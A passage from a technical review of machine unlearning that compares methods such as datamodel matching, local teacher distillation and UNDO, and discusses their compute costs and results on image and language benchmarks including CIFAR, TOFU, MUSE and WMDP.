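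3. When a request arrives, subtract the estimated effects of the forget set from the original model's output f(x): h(x) = f(x) − Σ βᵢ(x), summing over the forget set.
4. Run oracle matching with h(x) as the target.

Suppose the original model gives a photo a logit of 6 for "truck", and two forgotten photos have coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5. Subtracting both coefficients gives a target of 4. A developer could stop at step 3 and correct each output as needed, but the weights would still contain the forget set's influence, and every new input would need its own regression.

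The ten-point example shows one way the prediction can go wrong. A random half contains five points, whose average is 3 with the forget point and 1 without it. The regression therefore estimates the forget point's effect as 2, and subtracting this from the full-data average of 2 gives a target of 0 instead of 1. One example counts for more in a smaller data set, so coefficients learned from halves can be too large. This may partly explain why Georgiev and colleagues got slightly better results after multiplying all the coefficients by about 0.9.

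Keeping only the coefficient for each example's effect on itself worked for random forget sets. It did clearly worse for forget sets of similar images, because such images reinforce one another and removing them together has a larger effect.

With the full coefficients, datamodel matching came close to retraining on KLoM and did nearly as well as matching with real oracle outputs. It beat gradient ascent, SCRUB and further training on the retain set. Those baselines often scored worse overall than the unchanged original model, even though Georgiev and colleagues tuned them on KLoM for each forget set. Datamodel matching's largest remaining errors were on unusual images in the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the extra training reverses some of the overfitting from the original run, which a retrained model would also have.

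The main objection is the compute needed for step 1, which their reported figures leave out because a developer runs that step only once. They trained 20,000 models for the main results, though 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. If training on half the data takes half the compute, training 1,000 models takes as much compute as 500 full training runs. Even if each unlearning run then uses 95% less compute than retraining, the developer saves compute overall only after about 530 separate requests.

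TRAK, a faster attribution method based on influence functions, needs about 1,000 times less compute than training the 20,000 models. By the same reckoning, TRAK uses as much compute as about ten training runs, and the developer would break even after 11 requests. TRAK's predictions were less accurate, but datamodel matching with TRAK still beat the earlier methods for the same amount of fine-tuning.

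Two other limits are harder to remove. After many deletions, the model may drift so far from the original that the coefficients no longer describe it. Predicting a full output also takes a separate regression for each class, which is manageable for ten classes but not for a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

### Targets from held-out images

*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* avoids attribution by assuming that forgotten images should look to the model like images it has never seen. For each batch of forgotten images, the method does the following:

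1. Draw held-out images with the same number from each class.
2. Run them through a frozen copy of the original model and average the predicted probabilities.
3. Train the student towards this average on every forgotten image in the batch, and towards the true labels on a batch from the retain set.

Compared with gradient difference, the only notable extra computation is one forward pass per step, which can be avoided by storing the held-out predictions in advance.

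However, the averaging discards most of the information a retrained model would provide. In a random batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, each class makes up roughly a tenth, so the average gives every class a probability near 0.1. Forgotten images of a truck and a cat have the same target, which is close to the output of an untrained bad teacher. With 10% of the data forgotten, the students still classified 96.7% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 94.3% for the retrained model. They evidently never reached the target, presumably because training on the retain set prevented it.

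This also explains why using the retrained model as the teacher on the held-out images made almost no difference. The average gap from retraining was 2.02 points, compared with 1.99 when the original model was the teacher. Averaging removed about 88% to 97% of the disagreement between the two teachers. The retrained teacher worked better for forgetting a whole class, because every image in the batch then has the same label and the average reflects the teacher's predictions for that class.

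The table gives the gap from retraining in percentage points, averaged over retain accuracy, forget accuracy, test accuracy and a membership inference attack. The experiments used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a transformer for TinyImageNet, with three seeds each.

| Random forget set | Original | Bad teacher | Reference-guided | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 3.88 | 1.94 | 1.21 | 1.64 |
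| CIFAR-10, 10% | 3.88 | 2.39 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 4.79 | 2.37 | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| TinyImageNet, 1% | 19.21 | 6.83 | 5.82 | 3.73 |
| TinyImageNet, 10% | 19.58 | 6.99 | 3.05 | 5.93 |
| TinyImageNet, 50% | 23.58 | 6.72 | 1.37 | 3.32 |

The reference-guided method came closest to the retrained model in four of the six settings. With 10% of TinyImageNet forgotten, the attack scored 49.9 on its model and 50.3 on the retrained one, where 50 is chance. The attack scored 28.2 on the bad-teaching model, so forgotten images looked less like training data than unseen images did. But the reference-guided model's test accuracy was only 52.7%, compared with 59.3% for retraining and 55.7% for bad teaching. The target contains little information about any single image, so the good attack result may come as much from the balance between the two loss terms as from the held-out data.

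The held-out images have to come from the same source as the training data, so the experiments set aside about 9% of the training images. On TinyImageNet, using only 1% of the held-out images (90 images) gave most of the benefit. Since 90 images can't cover the dataset's 200 classes, the exact composition of the target seems to matter little.

### A small teacher trained near the forget set

An average over held-out images is least useful when a deletion request covers only part of a class. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* deletes half of the couches from CIFAR-100. A retrained ResNet-56 still recognises 47.4% of the deleted couches, because it learned from the other half. The right target therefore varies even among images with the same label.

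Wrong targets do most of their damage to retained examples that resemble the deleted ones. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* proves for linear regression that ascent on one deleted example raises the expected squared loss on a retained example roughly in proportion to the squared dot product of the two inputs. The increase is about 16 times as large for a dot product of 0.8 as for one of 0.2. Overall accuracy can hide this damage. After gradient ascent on the deleted couches, the network still classified 98.6% of all retained images correctly, but only 66.6% of the retained couches.

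The proposed remedy, Local Teacher Distillation, trains a teacher on the part of the retain set that matters most for the forgotten images:

1. Use the original model's internal vectors to find the 1,000 retained images most similar to the average forgotten image.
2. Train a small network, a ResNet-8, from scratch on those images and their true labels.
3. Record its probabilities on the forget set, keeping the three most likely classes for each image.
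4. Train the original model towards these probabilities on the forget set and towards the true labels on the retain set.

The small teacher was not trained on the deleted images, so its outputs on them approximate a retrained model's with much less compute. The table compares the results with those of two baselines, averaged over five runs.

| | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Influence unlearning | Local teacher |
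|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, deleted couches | 47.4% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 53.4% |
| Accuracy, retained couches | 99.7% | 66.6% | 74.6% | 97.4% |
| Accuracy, test couches | 49.6% | 31.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% |
| Time in seconds | 1,559 | 2 | 30 | 227 |

The local teacher took about 15% as long as retraining and matched the retrained model much more closely than the other methods did on all three groups of couches. Its average gap from retraining on the usual overall measures was 2.4 points, compared with 6.6 for influence unlearning, the next best method. The advantage shrank when the researchers deleted 90% of the couches, and accuracy on the few retained couches fell to 75.6%, compared with 98.8% after retraining.

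The teacher's training images mattered a great deal. A teacher trained on 1,000 random retained images recognised 0.3% of the deleted couches, while one trained on the nearest images recognised 47.9%. But a random sample of that size contains only about five couches, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of having enough couches.

The method needs the full retain set for both the search and the final training. It also assumes that the forgotten images resemble one another, because an average of couches and sharks has no useful neighbours. For mixed forget sets, *Forgetting Has Neighbors* suggests grouping the images and finding neighbours for each group, possibly with a separate teacher for each.

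A further test shows why the teacher has to start from scratch. When the researchers trained a small teacher network on the original model's internal vectors instead of on the images, it recognised 98.5% of the deleted couches, because the vectors already encoded what the original model had learned from those couches. The student trained to match this teacher recognised 99.4%.

### Where the student starts

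The students in all these methods start from the original model's weights too. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tests whether an ideal teacher can make up for that. The researchers trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and trained the ideal teacher, an oracle, on the English text alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, one starting from the original model and the other from random weights.

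Both students matched the oracle almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that began as the original model relearned it quickly, while the fresh student took about as long as the oracle. The same happened in a second experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Oracle matching also starts from the original model, so its good KLoM scores don't rule out knowledge left in the weights.

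Without an oracle, a developer can unlearn first and then distil the result into a fresh network. The researchers did this with three teachers, made by gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model towards uniform outputs on the forget data. In all three cases the student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes about as slowly as the oracle. *DUET* (2026) instead distils the refusals that a prompt elicits from a language model.

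Training a fresh student takes a lot of compute, so *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* also proposes a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN.

Here N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, β sets its scale and α sets the amount of damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times the noise. The student starts as the unlearned model at α = 0 and as a randomly initialised network at α = β = 1. It then trains to match the outputs of the unlearned model, its teacher, until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on retained skills or has gone through the training data once.

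More damage slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. The noise mattered less than the shrinking. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle's resistance with 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining.

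That is a small saving for a developer who has a complete list of examples to delete, since retraining would guarantee the result for a little more compute. The method makes more sense for removing a skill from a model trained on unlabelled text. Retraining would require labelling the whole training set to find the relevant material, while UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of it. The method also adds little compute for developers who already plan to distil a model into one that is cheaper to run.

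The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. The researchers applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, to remove the hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP. They shrank the weights by a quarter and added no noise. The model resisted relearning better than it did after unlearning alone, but it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of the original training data.

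### What a fresh student can inherit

Starting the student from scratch removes only the knowledge that isn't reflected in the teacher's outputs. In the ten-point example, a student that copies the original model ends at θ = 2 wherever it starts, so the forget point still has its full influence on the student.

The arithmetic experiment shows a milder case. The RMU teacher still answered 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems correctly, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction was only 62%. The MaxEnt teacher scored 1.3% and 80%. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt teacher's student, which the researchers attribute to the RMU teacher's poorer balance between forgetting and retaining.

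Smaller traces could pass to the student in the same way. If an unlearned classifier is still unusually confident on a forgotten image, a student trained to match it on that image will learn the same confidence, which a membership inference attack could detect. Leaving the forget set out of the distillation data would prevent this direct transfer, if the developer could find every example. The teacher's outputs on the retain set would still carry some of the forget set's influence, as they do in SCRUB.

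## Cost, closeness and failures when the families are run side by side

Approximate unlearning makes sense only if it takes much less compute than retraining and still produces a model close to the retrained one. Figures from different papers rarely agree, but some groups have run many methods side by side. Their rankings also differ, mostly because the groups used different forget sets, tuning and measures of closeness.

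### Counting the work

A forward pass computes the model's output for one example, and a backward pass computes the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic because each layer needs gradients for both its weights and its inputs. If one forward pass is one unit of work, a training step on one example takes about three units.

With N training examples, m of them to forget and E epochs (passes over the data), retraining takes 3E(N − m) units. Cadet and colleagues trained on 42,500 CIFAR-100 images for 182 epochs and removed 4,250 of the images, so retraining takes 3 × 182 × 38,250 units, or about 20.9 million. The table gives the totals for the three families in the same units. The bad teacher row uses the number of epochs from the original experiments, and the other methods that train in epochs are assumed to run for five.

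| Method | Passes over the data | Million units | Retraining takes | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5 over the forget set | 0.06 | 330 times as much | None |
| Gradient difference | 5 over both sets | 0.64 | 33 times | None |
| Fine-tuning | 5 over the retain set | 0.57 | 36 times | None |
| SCRUB | 5 over both sets | 0.85 | 25 times | One teacher |
| Bad teacher | 1 over the forget set and 30% of the retain set | 0.06 | 330 times | Two teachers |
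| Fisher forgetting | 1 over the retain set, with a backward pass for each of 100 classes | 7.7 | 2.7 times | One Fisher value per weight |
| SSD | 1 over all the data, 1 over the forget set | 0.14 | 150 times | Two Fisher values per weight |
| SSD, full-data values stored | 1 over the forget set | 0.01 | 1,600 times | Two Fisher values per weight |

The teacher-student methods take four units per example instead of three, because the teacher also needs a forward pass. A teacher or a set of Fisher values takes only about 44 megabytes for a ResNet-18, but storing either one can be a serious burden for a large model.

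A Newton step is harder to place in the table. With conjugate gradients, each iteration multiplies a vector by the Hessian, which takes about as much work as computing two gradients, or six units per example. One iteration over the whole retain set takes about 230,000 units, so 91 iterations would take as much work as retraining.

Gradient ascent and SSD with stored values are also the only methods in the table that can handle a request without the retain set.

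### Why Fisher forgetting can take longer than retraining

Foster and colleagues timed Fisher forgetting on ResNet-18s and found that it took 10 to 16 times as long as retraining, although by this count it should take a little over a third of the work. The table gives their times in seconds.

| Forget set | Retraining | Fisher forgetting | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random images, CIFAR-10 | 308 | 3,225 | 121 |
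| Rocket subclass, CIFAR-20 | 453 | 6,154 | 121 |
| A vehicle class, CIFAR-20 | 441 | 5,871 | 122 |
| Rocket class, CIFAR-100 | 1,805 | 28,744 | 120 |

The likely reason is that computing Fisher values requires a separate gradient for each example, because the gradients are squared before they are averaged. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, which a graphics processor can compute for 256 images at once.

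A simple implementation therefore handles one image at a time and runs a backward pass for every label the model might predict. In the CIFAR-100 example, that means 3.8 million backward passes on single images, compared with 27,300 batch updates for retraining. Each single-image pass leaves most of the processor idle. Running a pass for every label would also explain why Fisher forgetting took nearly twice as long with 20 classes as with 10, and almost five times as long with 100 as with 20.

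SSD uses only the real label, so it doesn't repeat the computation for each class. Its published code also saves time by running one backward pass per batch, but Lanyon and colleagues found that this computes the wrong quantity, so some of SSD's speed came from an error. Correct values require a separate gradient for each example, which takes more time if the gradients are computed one by one and more memory if they are computed in parallel.

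Foster and colleagues report that Fisher forgetting is 50 to 250 times slower than SSD, but their times for the random CIFAR-10 images make it only 27 times slower. Storing the full-data Fisher values cut SSD's computing time by 84% on later requests. SSD took 120 seconds to forget the rocket class on a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and 656 seconds on a vision transformer with 85 million. SSD also has no repair step, so repeated requests will eventually lower accuracy on the retain set.

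### Eighteen methods on images

Cadet and colleagues tested their 18 methods on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace (faces labelled by age group). They used a ResNet-18 on all five datasets and TinyViT, a small vision transformer, on all but UTKFace, for nine settings in total. In each setting, they removed a random 10% of the training data and applied the methods to ten original models trained with different seeds.

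Their main measure of closeness adds up relative errors in accuracy:

deviation = |a_retain − 1| + |a_forget − 1| + |a_test − 1|.

Each a is the unlearned model's accuracy on a given set divided by the retrained model's accuracy on the same set. For gradient ascent on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the ratios were 0.34, 0.60 and 0.44. They differ from 1 by 0.66, 0.40 and 0.56, which add up to about 1.6. The table shows the results for that setting.

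| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Deviation | Speed-up over retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100% | 55% | 55% | 0 | 1 |
| Original | 98% | 98% | 56% | 0.85 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 34% | 33% | 24% | 1.61 | 40 |
| Gradient difference | 89% | 59% | 49% | 0.29 | 12 |
| Bad teacher | 98% | 68% | 54% | 0.27 | 9 |
| SCRUB | 97% | 50% | 53% | 0.15 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 55% | 54% | 0.05 | 5 |

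On CIFAR-100, gradient ascent was by far the fastest method and the only one that ended farther from the retrained model than the original model had been. It produced usable models in eight of the nine settings, and in all eight the original model deviated less from the retrained one.

Gradient difference and bad teaching had almost the same deviation for different reasons. Gradient difference got close to the right forget accuracy but damaged performance on the retained and test images. Bad teaching did little damage to either but left forget accuracy 13 points too high.

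The order of the methods changed from one setting to another, as these deviations show:

| Model | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, TinyViT | CIFAR-100, TinyViT | Faces, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.34 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Bad teacher | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| SCRUB | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
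| Fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Bad teaching matched the retrained model very well on faces but was no better than gradient difference on CIFAR-10 with TinyViT. MNIST was again too easy to be informative, because the original model's deviation was only 0.01.

The curvature methods did worst. Cadet and colleagues counted a method as failed in a setting unless it produced a usable model from each of the ten originals. Fisher forgetting failed in all nine settings and influence unlearning in six. In the other three, influence unlearning had the same deviation as the original model to two decimal places, and a membership inference attack was just as accurate on both, so the method had apparently changed almost nothing. Neither method has a later step that could repair a bad correction.

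The membership inference attack distinguished the remaining methods much less clearly. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the attack was 73% accurate on the original model and 49% on the retrained one. It was between 48% and 51% accurate on the models produced by gradient difference, bad teaching, SCRUB and fine-tuning, even though those models' own accuracies were very different.

Like U-LiRA, the attack can miss damage that affects forgotten and unseen images equally. This happened with Masked Small Gradients (MSG), a competition entry that Cadet and colleagues rank first overall. MSG resets the weights with the smallest gradients and then trains on the retain set. In this setting, its accuracy was 38% on both forgotten and test images, 17 points below the retrained model on each, yet the attack was exactly 50% accurate.

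The attack can also average near 50% while giving consistent results on individual images. With the retrained model, which never saw the forget set, it labelled the same 10% of those images as forgotten for all ten seeds. If each label were an independent coin toss, this would happen for about 0.1% of the images. The attack was probably responding to how hard each image is.

### The cost of tuning

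The speed-ups above cover only the final unlearning run. Cadet and colleagues first tried 300 combinations of settings for each method, in three searches of 100. If an average trial takes as long as the final run, those searches take as long as 58 retrainings for fine-tuning, about 25 for gradient difference, about 32 for bad teaching and about 79 for SCRUB.

Each fine-tuning run saves about 81% of the time retraining takes, so a developer who can reuse the settings recovers the search time after 72 requests. With SCRUB, it would take about 107. A developer who has to tune again for each forget set would do better to retrain.

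The other difficulty is that the search penalised each trial for differing from the retrained model's accuracy on the retain, forget and validation sets, and for the success of a membership inference attack. A real developer couldn't score trials this way, so the results show what each method can do with good settings, which may be much better than what a developer would get. This makes gradient ascent's failures stronger evidence against it, because even this search found no settings at which gradient ascent beat the untouched model.

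The tuned methods also trained for longer than in the count at the start of this section. A fivefold speed-up for fine-tuning corresponds to about 35 passes over the retain set instead of 5. Small differences in speed mean little, since in the published times the original ResNet-18 trained about 10% faster than the retrained model, even though it used more data.

### Fine-tuning as a control

Fine-tuning continues training the original model on the retain set and never uses the forget set. Gradient difference, SCRUB and bad teaching also train on retained data, so some of their success may come from that training alone. Fine-tuning with the same amount of compute shows how much. If a method does no better than fine-tuning, its treatment of the forget set probably isn't helping.

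Cadet and colleagues sorted the methods into three groups by deviation in each of the nine settings. Fine-tuning was in the best group eight times, gradient difference five, SCRUB four and bad teaching twice. Fine-tuning's lead was smaller on the membership inference attack, with counts of six, five, five and four in the same order. However, the methods did not use equal compute. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, bad teaching had almost the same deviation as fine-tuning and ran six times as fast.

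The 2023 NeurIPS competition produced the opposite result. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, fine-tuning had the worst forgetting score of all the methods tested. Entrants had to make a photo-based age estimation model forget all the images of certain people, in no more than about a fifth of the time needed for retraining.

The organisers scored each forgotten image separately. They ran it through 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models and looked for the output threshold, or pair of thresholds, that best separated the two groups. They converted the error rates into an estimate of ε, the parameter in the definition of approximate unlearning. If the best threshold misclassifies 20% of each group, ε is about log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. An image's points halved with each additional 0.5 of ε. The final score was the average across images multiplied by the unlearned model's retain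 and test accuracy relative to retraining.

The choice of measure partly explains the disagreement about fine-tuning, because several methods with similar gaps in forget accuracy had very different forgetting scores. But fine-tuning in the competition also left forget accuracy at 93.6%, compared with 85.6% after retraining. Settings chosen to match the retrained model's accuracy would probably have closed that gap, and removing every photograph of a person may also be harder than removing scattered images. The time limit doesn't explain the disagreement, because the tuned CIFAR-100 runs took 19% of the retraining time and would have met it.

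Other experiments confirm that fine-tuning can make a network forget too much or too little. Foster and colleagues fine-tuned a network for five epochs on CIFAR-100 without the rocket class. It forgot rockets completely, but its accuracy on the other classes fell to 64%, compared with 73% after retraining.

Several of the top competition entries had better forgetting scores and better final scores than gradient difference and SCRUB. The organisers then tested how well the methods transferred to a data set of handwritten characters, first with unchanged settings and then after a small search over three values for each of three settings. Only some of the top entries still beat the older methods, and random relabelling, one of the oldest, did better than some of those entries. One entry, which prunes 99% of the weights and then retrains on the retain set, was by far the best with unchanged settings.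 On the face data, it had the best forgetting score but also lost the most points for reduced accuracy.

Evaluation on this scale takes far more compute than unlearning. The full version of the test repeats the comparison 20 times with fresh models, which requires 40,960 training runs. Reusing the same original and retrained models reduced this to 2,048 runs and gave nearly the same scores and the same ranking. The competition used the version that needs the least compute, which starts every unlearning run from a single original model, and it underestimated the winning entry. The organisers point out that approximate unlearning loses its purpose if checking the result takes more compute than retraining. One thorough evaluation could serve many unlearning requests, but only if the method behaves predictably on new forget sets.

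### Changing the forget set without retuning

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested this by running 23 methods with the settings from their original papers. It didn't include plain gradient ascent, gradient difference or ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of forget set. Each cell shows forget accuracy, then test accuracy, in per cent.

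| Forget set | Retrained | SCRUB | Bad teacher | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images of one class | 93 / 93 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 93 | 0 / 82 |
| 1,000 random images | 90 / 93 | 100 / 93 | 99 / 92 | 52 / 50 |
| A whole class | 0 / 84 | 0 / 84 | 2 / 84 | 0 / 84 |
| 1,000 images with the lowest loss | 93 / 93 | 100 / 93 | 99 / 92 | 66 / 82 |
| 1,000 images with the highest loss | 67 / 93 | 99 / 93 | 81 / 92 | 41 / 65 |

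All three methods matched retraining closely when forgetting a whole class. When forgetting random images, SCRUB and bad teaching left the forget accuracy almost unchanged, while SSD ruined the network. SSD kept 89% accuracy on the retained data with the same threshold in the test by Foster and colleagues, but that test used a different network and removed only 100 random images. SSD's good results on whole classes are therefore weak evidence of how it will handle other requests.

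Li and colleagues call the low-loss images the worst case for unlearning and the high-loss images the best case, because attacks more often classify the high-loss images as unseen. But judged by distance from the retrained model, the high-loss images appear harder for SCRUB and bad teaching. SCRUB's forget accuracy exceeded the retrained model's by 7 points on the low-loss images and 32 points on the high-loss ones. Retraining without an unusual image changes the model's prediction for it more, so a method that barely changes the model makes a larger error on such images.

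The two teacher-student methods, SCRUB and bad teaching, also make opposite errors that can't be seen from accuracy. After Li and colleagues used each method to remove 1,000 images of one class, the network still classified nearly all of them correctly. An attack based on the model's confidence labelled 14% of those images as unseen when applied to the retrained model, 2% after SCRUB and 100% after bad teaching. SCRUB had left the network almost as confident as before, while bad teaching had made it much less confident than a retrained one.

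The curvature methods did as badly as in the tuned comparison. A second-order influence update left forget accuracy at 100% even when the whole class was meant to be forgotten. Li and colleagues tested Fisher forgetting in a separate set-up with a weaker original model, and it cut test accuracy from 81% to between 56% and 58%.

The same methods ran much faster here than in the tuned comparison, even though both groups used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For random forget sets, the next table shows each method's speed-up over retraining and the difference, in percentage points, between its forget accuracy and the retrained model's. "CT", another competition entry, transposes the weights of the convolutional layers and then trains on the retain set.

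| Method | Speed-up, published settings | Speed-up, tuned | Forget gap, published settings | Forget gap, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad teacher | 250 | 52 | +9 | 0 |
| SCRUB | 33 | 2.6 | +10 | −2 |
| CT | 45 | 17 | −22 | −5 |
| MSG | 42 | 6.8 | −2 | −2 |

For the first three methods, the runs with published settings were faster than the tuned runs but ended much farther from retraining. SCRUB's tuned runs took about 13 times as large a share of retraining time as its runs with published settings. A paper that reports speed from one set of runs and closeness from the other can make a method look better than it was in any single run. Tuning may not account for the whole difference, because the forget sets had 1,000 images in one set of runs and 4,250 in the other.

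Tuning also explains most of the disagreement about CT, which Cadet and colleagues recommend as a baseline. Its inventors chose its competition settings for photographs of faces. With those settings, its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 27 points below that of a retrained model. After tuning, the gap was 6 points.

Speed-ups also depend on how long retraining takes. SSD was about 125 times as fast as retraining in Li and colleagues' test but only 2.5 times as fast in Foster and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, where retraining stopped early and took five minutes. Fisher forgetting was 60 times faster than retraining in one study and at least 10 times slower in the other, probably because the set-ups differed, as the original Fisher experiments used much smaller data sets.

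Weight distance was not a useful measure in either benchmark. Cadet and colleagues found that no method came close to the retrained weights and that most unlearned models stayed closer to the original. Li and colleagues measured the same distance, 0.0208, for SSD and for the second-order update on random images, although one method had destroyed the model and the other had left it unchanged.

### A text classifier with a short retraining run

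In *Machine Unlearning*, Cosentino, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared the families on text. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million weights, to sort 108,000 news items into four topics, then removed 30,000 items at random, 7,500 from each topic. The paper's text and tables give different running times for three of the methods, so the table here shows both.

| Model | Accuracy, forgotten items | Loss, forgotten items | Test accuracy | Seconds |
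|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 0.16 | 93% | – |
| Retrained | 93.2% | 0.203 | 93.1% | 540 |
| Gradient difference | 93.7% | 0.189 | 93.4% | 300 or 360 |
| Influence update | 94.8% | 0.163 | 93.4% | 120 or 360 |
| Distillation from the retrained model | 94.1% | 0.180 | 93.1% | 395, plus 540 for the teacher |
| SISA | 83.7% | 2.60 | 83.6% | 620 or 980 |

Retraining raised the loss on the forgotten items from 0.16 to 0.203. Gradient difference produced about two-thirds of that increase and the influence update almost none, in line with the results on images. Distillation produced only about half, even though its teacher was the retrained model. The student trained for a single pass, using only the teacher's outputs for retained items, and Georgiev and colleagues had already found that matching has to include the forgotten items too.

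Gradient difference did much better here than on CIFAR-100, partly because the model had less to unlearn. The original model was only about two points more accurate on the forgotten items than the retrained one, compared with 43 points on CIFAR-100. Cosentino and colleagues also stabilised the method by freezing part of the network, limiting the size of the gradients and taking two retain steps for every forget step. They used one fixed seed, so some of the small differences between methods may be due to chance.

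Approximate unlearning was only 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than retraining. DistilBERT is pretrained on general text, so retraining took just three passes over 78,000 items, or 234,000 examples processed. Even a single pass over the forget set, with two retain batches of the same size for each forget batch, processes 90,000. Approximate unlearning saves little when retraining is a short fine-tuning run, unless the forget set is small.

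SISA, the exact method that trains separate models on parts of the data, lost its advantage because the 30,000 deleted items were spread over all eight parts, so every part needed retraining. Deleting four items took 435 seconds, about a fifth less time than ordinary retraining. Li and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, where SISA with five parts took 97% as long as retraining and had a test accuracy about nine points lower than a single network.

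A membership inference attack was almost useless on DistilBERT. Cosentino and colleagues measured the chance that the attack ranks a random forgotten item as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one, where 0.5 equals random guessing. This was 0.512 for the original model and 0.505 for the retrained one. The influence update matched retraining at 0.505, although it had barely changed the model's loss on the forgotten items.

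## The same baselines in language models

Image benchmarks can compare every method with a model retrained from scratch, but developers of large language models rarely have one. Their training data is also too large to revisit for each unlearning request, so a sample or a substitute serves as the retain set. For example, to remove knowledge of biological hazards from Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* used 4,000 Wikipedia passages to represent everything the model should keep.

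The forget set can be just as loose. To remove knowledge of dangerous viruses, for example, a developer collects texts on the subject. The goal then shifts from matching a retrained model to suppressing certain outputs:

maximise L_F(θ) − γ · KL(original‖θ).

L_F is the loss on the forget texts, the KL divergence is averaged over the retain set, and γ sets the balance between them. The objective doesn't include the retrained model, so a model can do well on it by producing nonsense about viruses, which a retrained model wouldn't do.

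### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, creates an artificial setting in which retraining takes only a short fine-tuning run. The original model is a language model fine-tuned on all 4,000 question-answer pairs, and the retrained reference is the same starting model fine-tuned without the pairs about the authors to be forgotten.

The benchmark's forget quality starts from a truth ratio for each question:

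R = (average of p(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / p(correct answer)^(1/length).

The correct answer is reworded so that exact recall of the training text counts for less, and the exponents keep long answers from scoring lower just for their length. If a model gives the correct answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.8 and the wrong ones an average of 0.2, R is 0.25. A model that never learned about the author might give 0.30 and 0.27, for an R of 0.9.

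A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the unlearned and retrained models' truth ratios over the whole forget set. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and forget quality is the test's p-value, roughly 2·exp(−nD²) for n questions. A gap of D = 0.1 therefore passes the usual 0.05 threshold on the 5% forget set (200 questions, p ≈ 0.27) but fails on the 10% set (400 questions, p ≈ 0.04).

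Model utility, which is calculated without the retrained model, combines three measures (the probability of the correct answer, word overlap with it, and a score based on the truth ratio) on three sets of questions, about retained authors, real authors and world facts. It is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting values, so a single value near zero pulls it close to zero.

The truth ratio divides one probability by another, so a model can have the right ratio even if it gives every sensible answer a tiny probability. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that most methods greatly improved forget quality, but the text they produced was often very different from a retrained model's. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or gradient difference repeated the same tokens endlessly, and those unlearned with NPO produced gibberish to which the retrained model assigned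 a very low probability.

MUSE uses news articles and books to test whether a model can still reproduce the text it was meant to forget or answer questions about it, and whether membership inference can detect that the model trained on that text. WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers apply it to existing models without adding any facts first, and it has no retrained model for comparison. They usually aim for accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing, and use MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to check for damage. A model trained without the hazardous documents might still beat 25% through its general knowledge of biology, so the lowest score isn't necessarily the right one.

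### Shared comparisons

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) brought nine unlearning methods and all three benchmarks into one code base. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) used that code to compare its own method with ten existing ones on Llama 3.1 8B, with five trials each. The comparison includes UNDIAL, a distillation method described below, but not gradient ascent with a KL retain term, which penalises changes from the original model's outputs on the retain set. The Gauss-Newton researchers tested that variant on the older Llama-2-7B.

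The table shows both sets of results for forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors. Only forget quality measures closeness to a retrained model.

| Method | Forget quality, Llama 3.1 8B | Utility, Llama 3.1 8B | Forget quality, Llama-2-7B | Utility, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1 | – | 1 | 0.60 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.58 | 0.0000005 | 0.44 |
| Gradient difference | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.012 | 0.40 |
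| Ascent with KL retain term | – | – | 0.0000001 | 0.43 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.63 | – | – |
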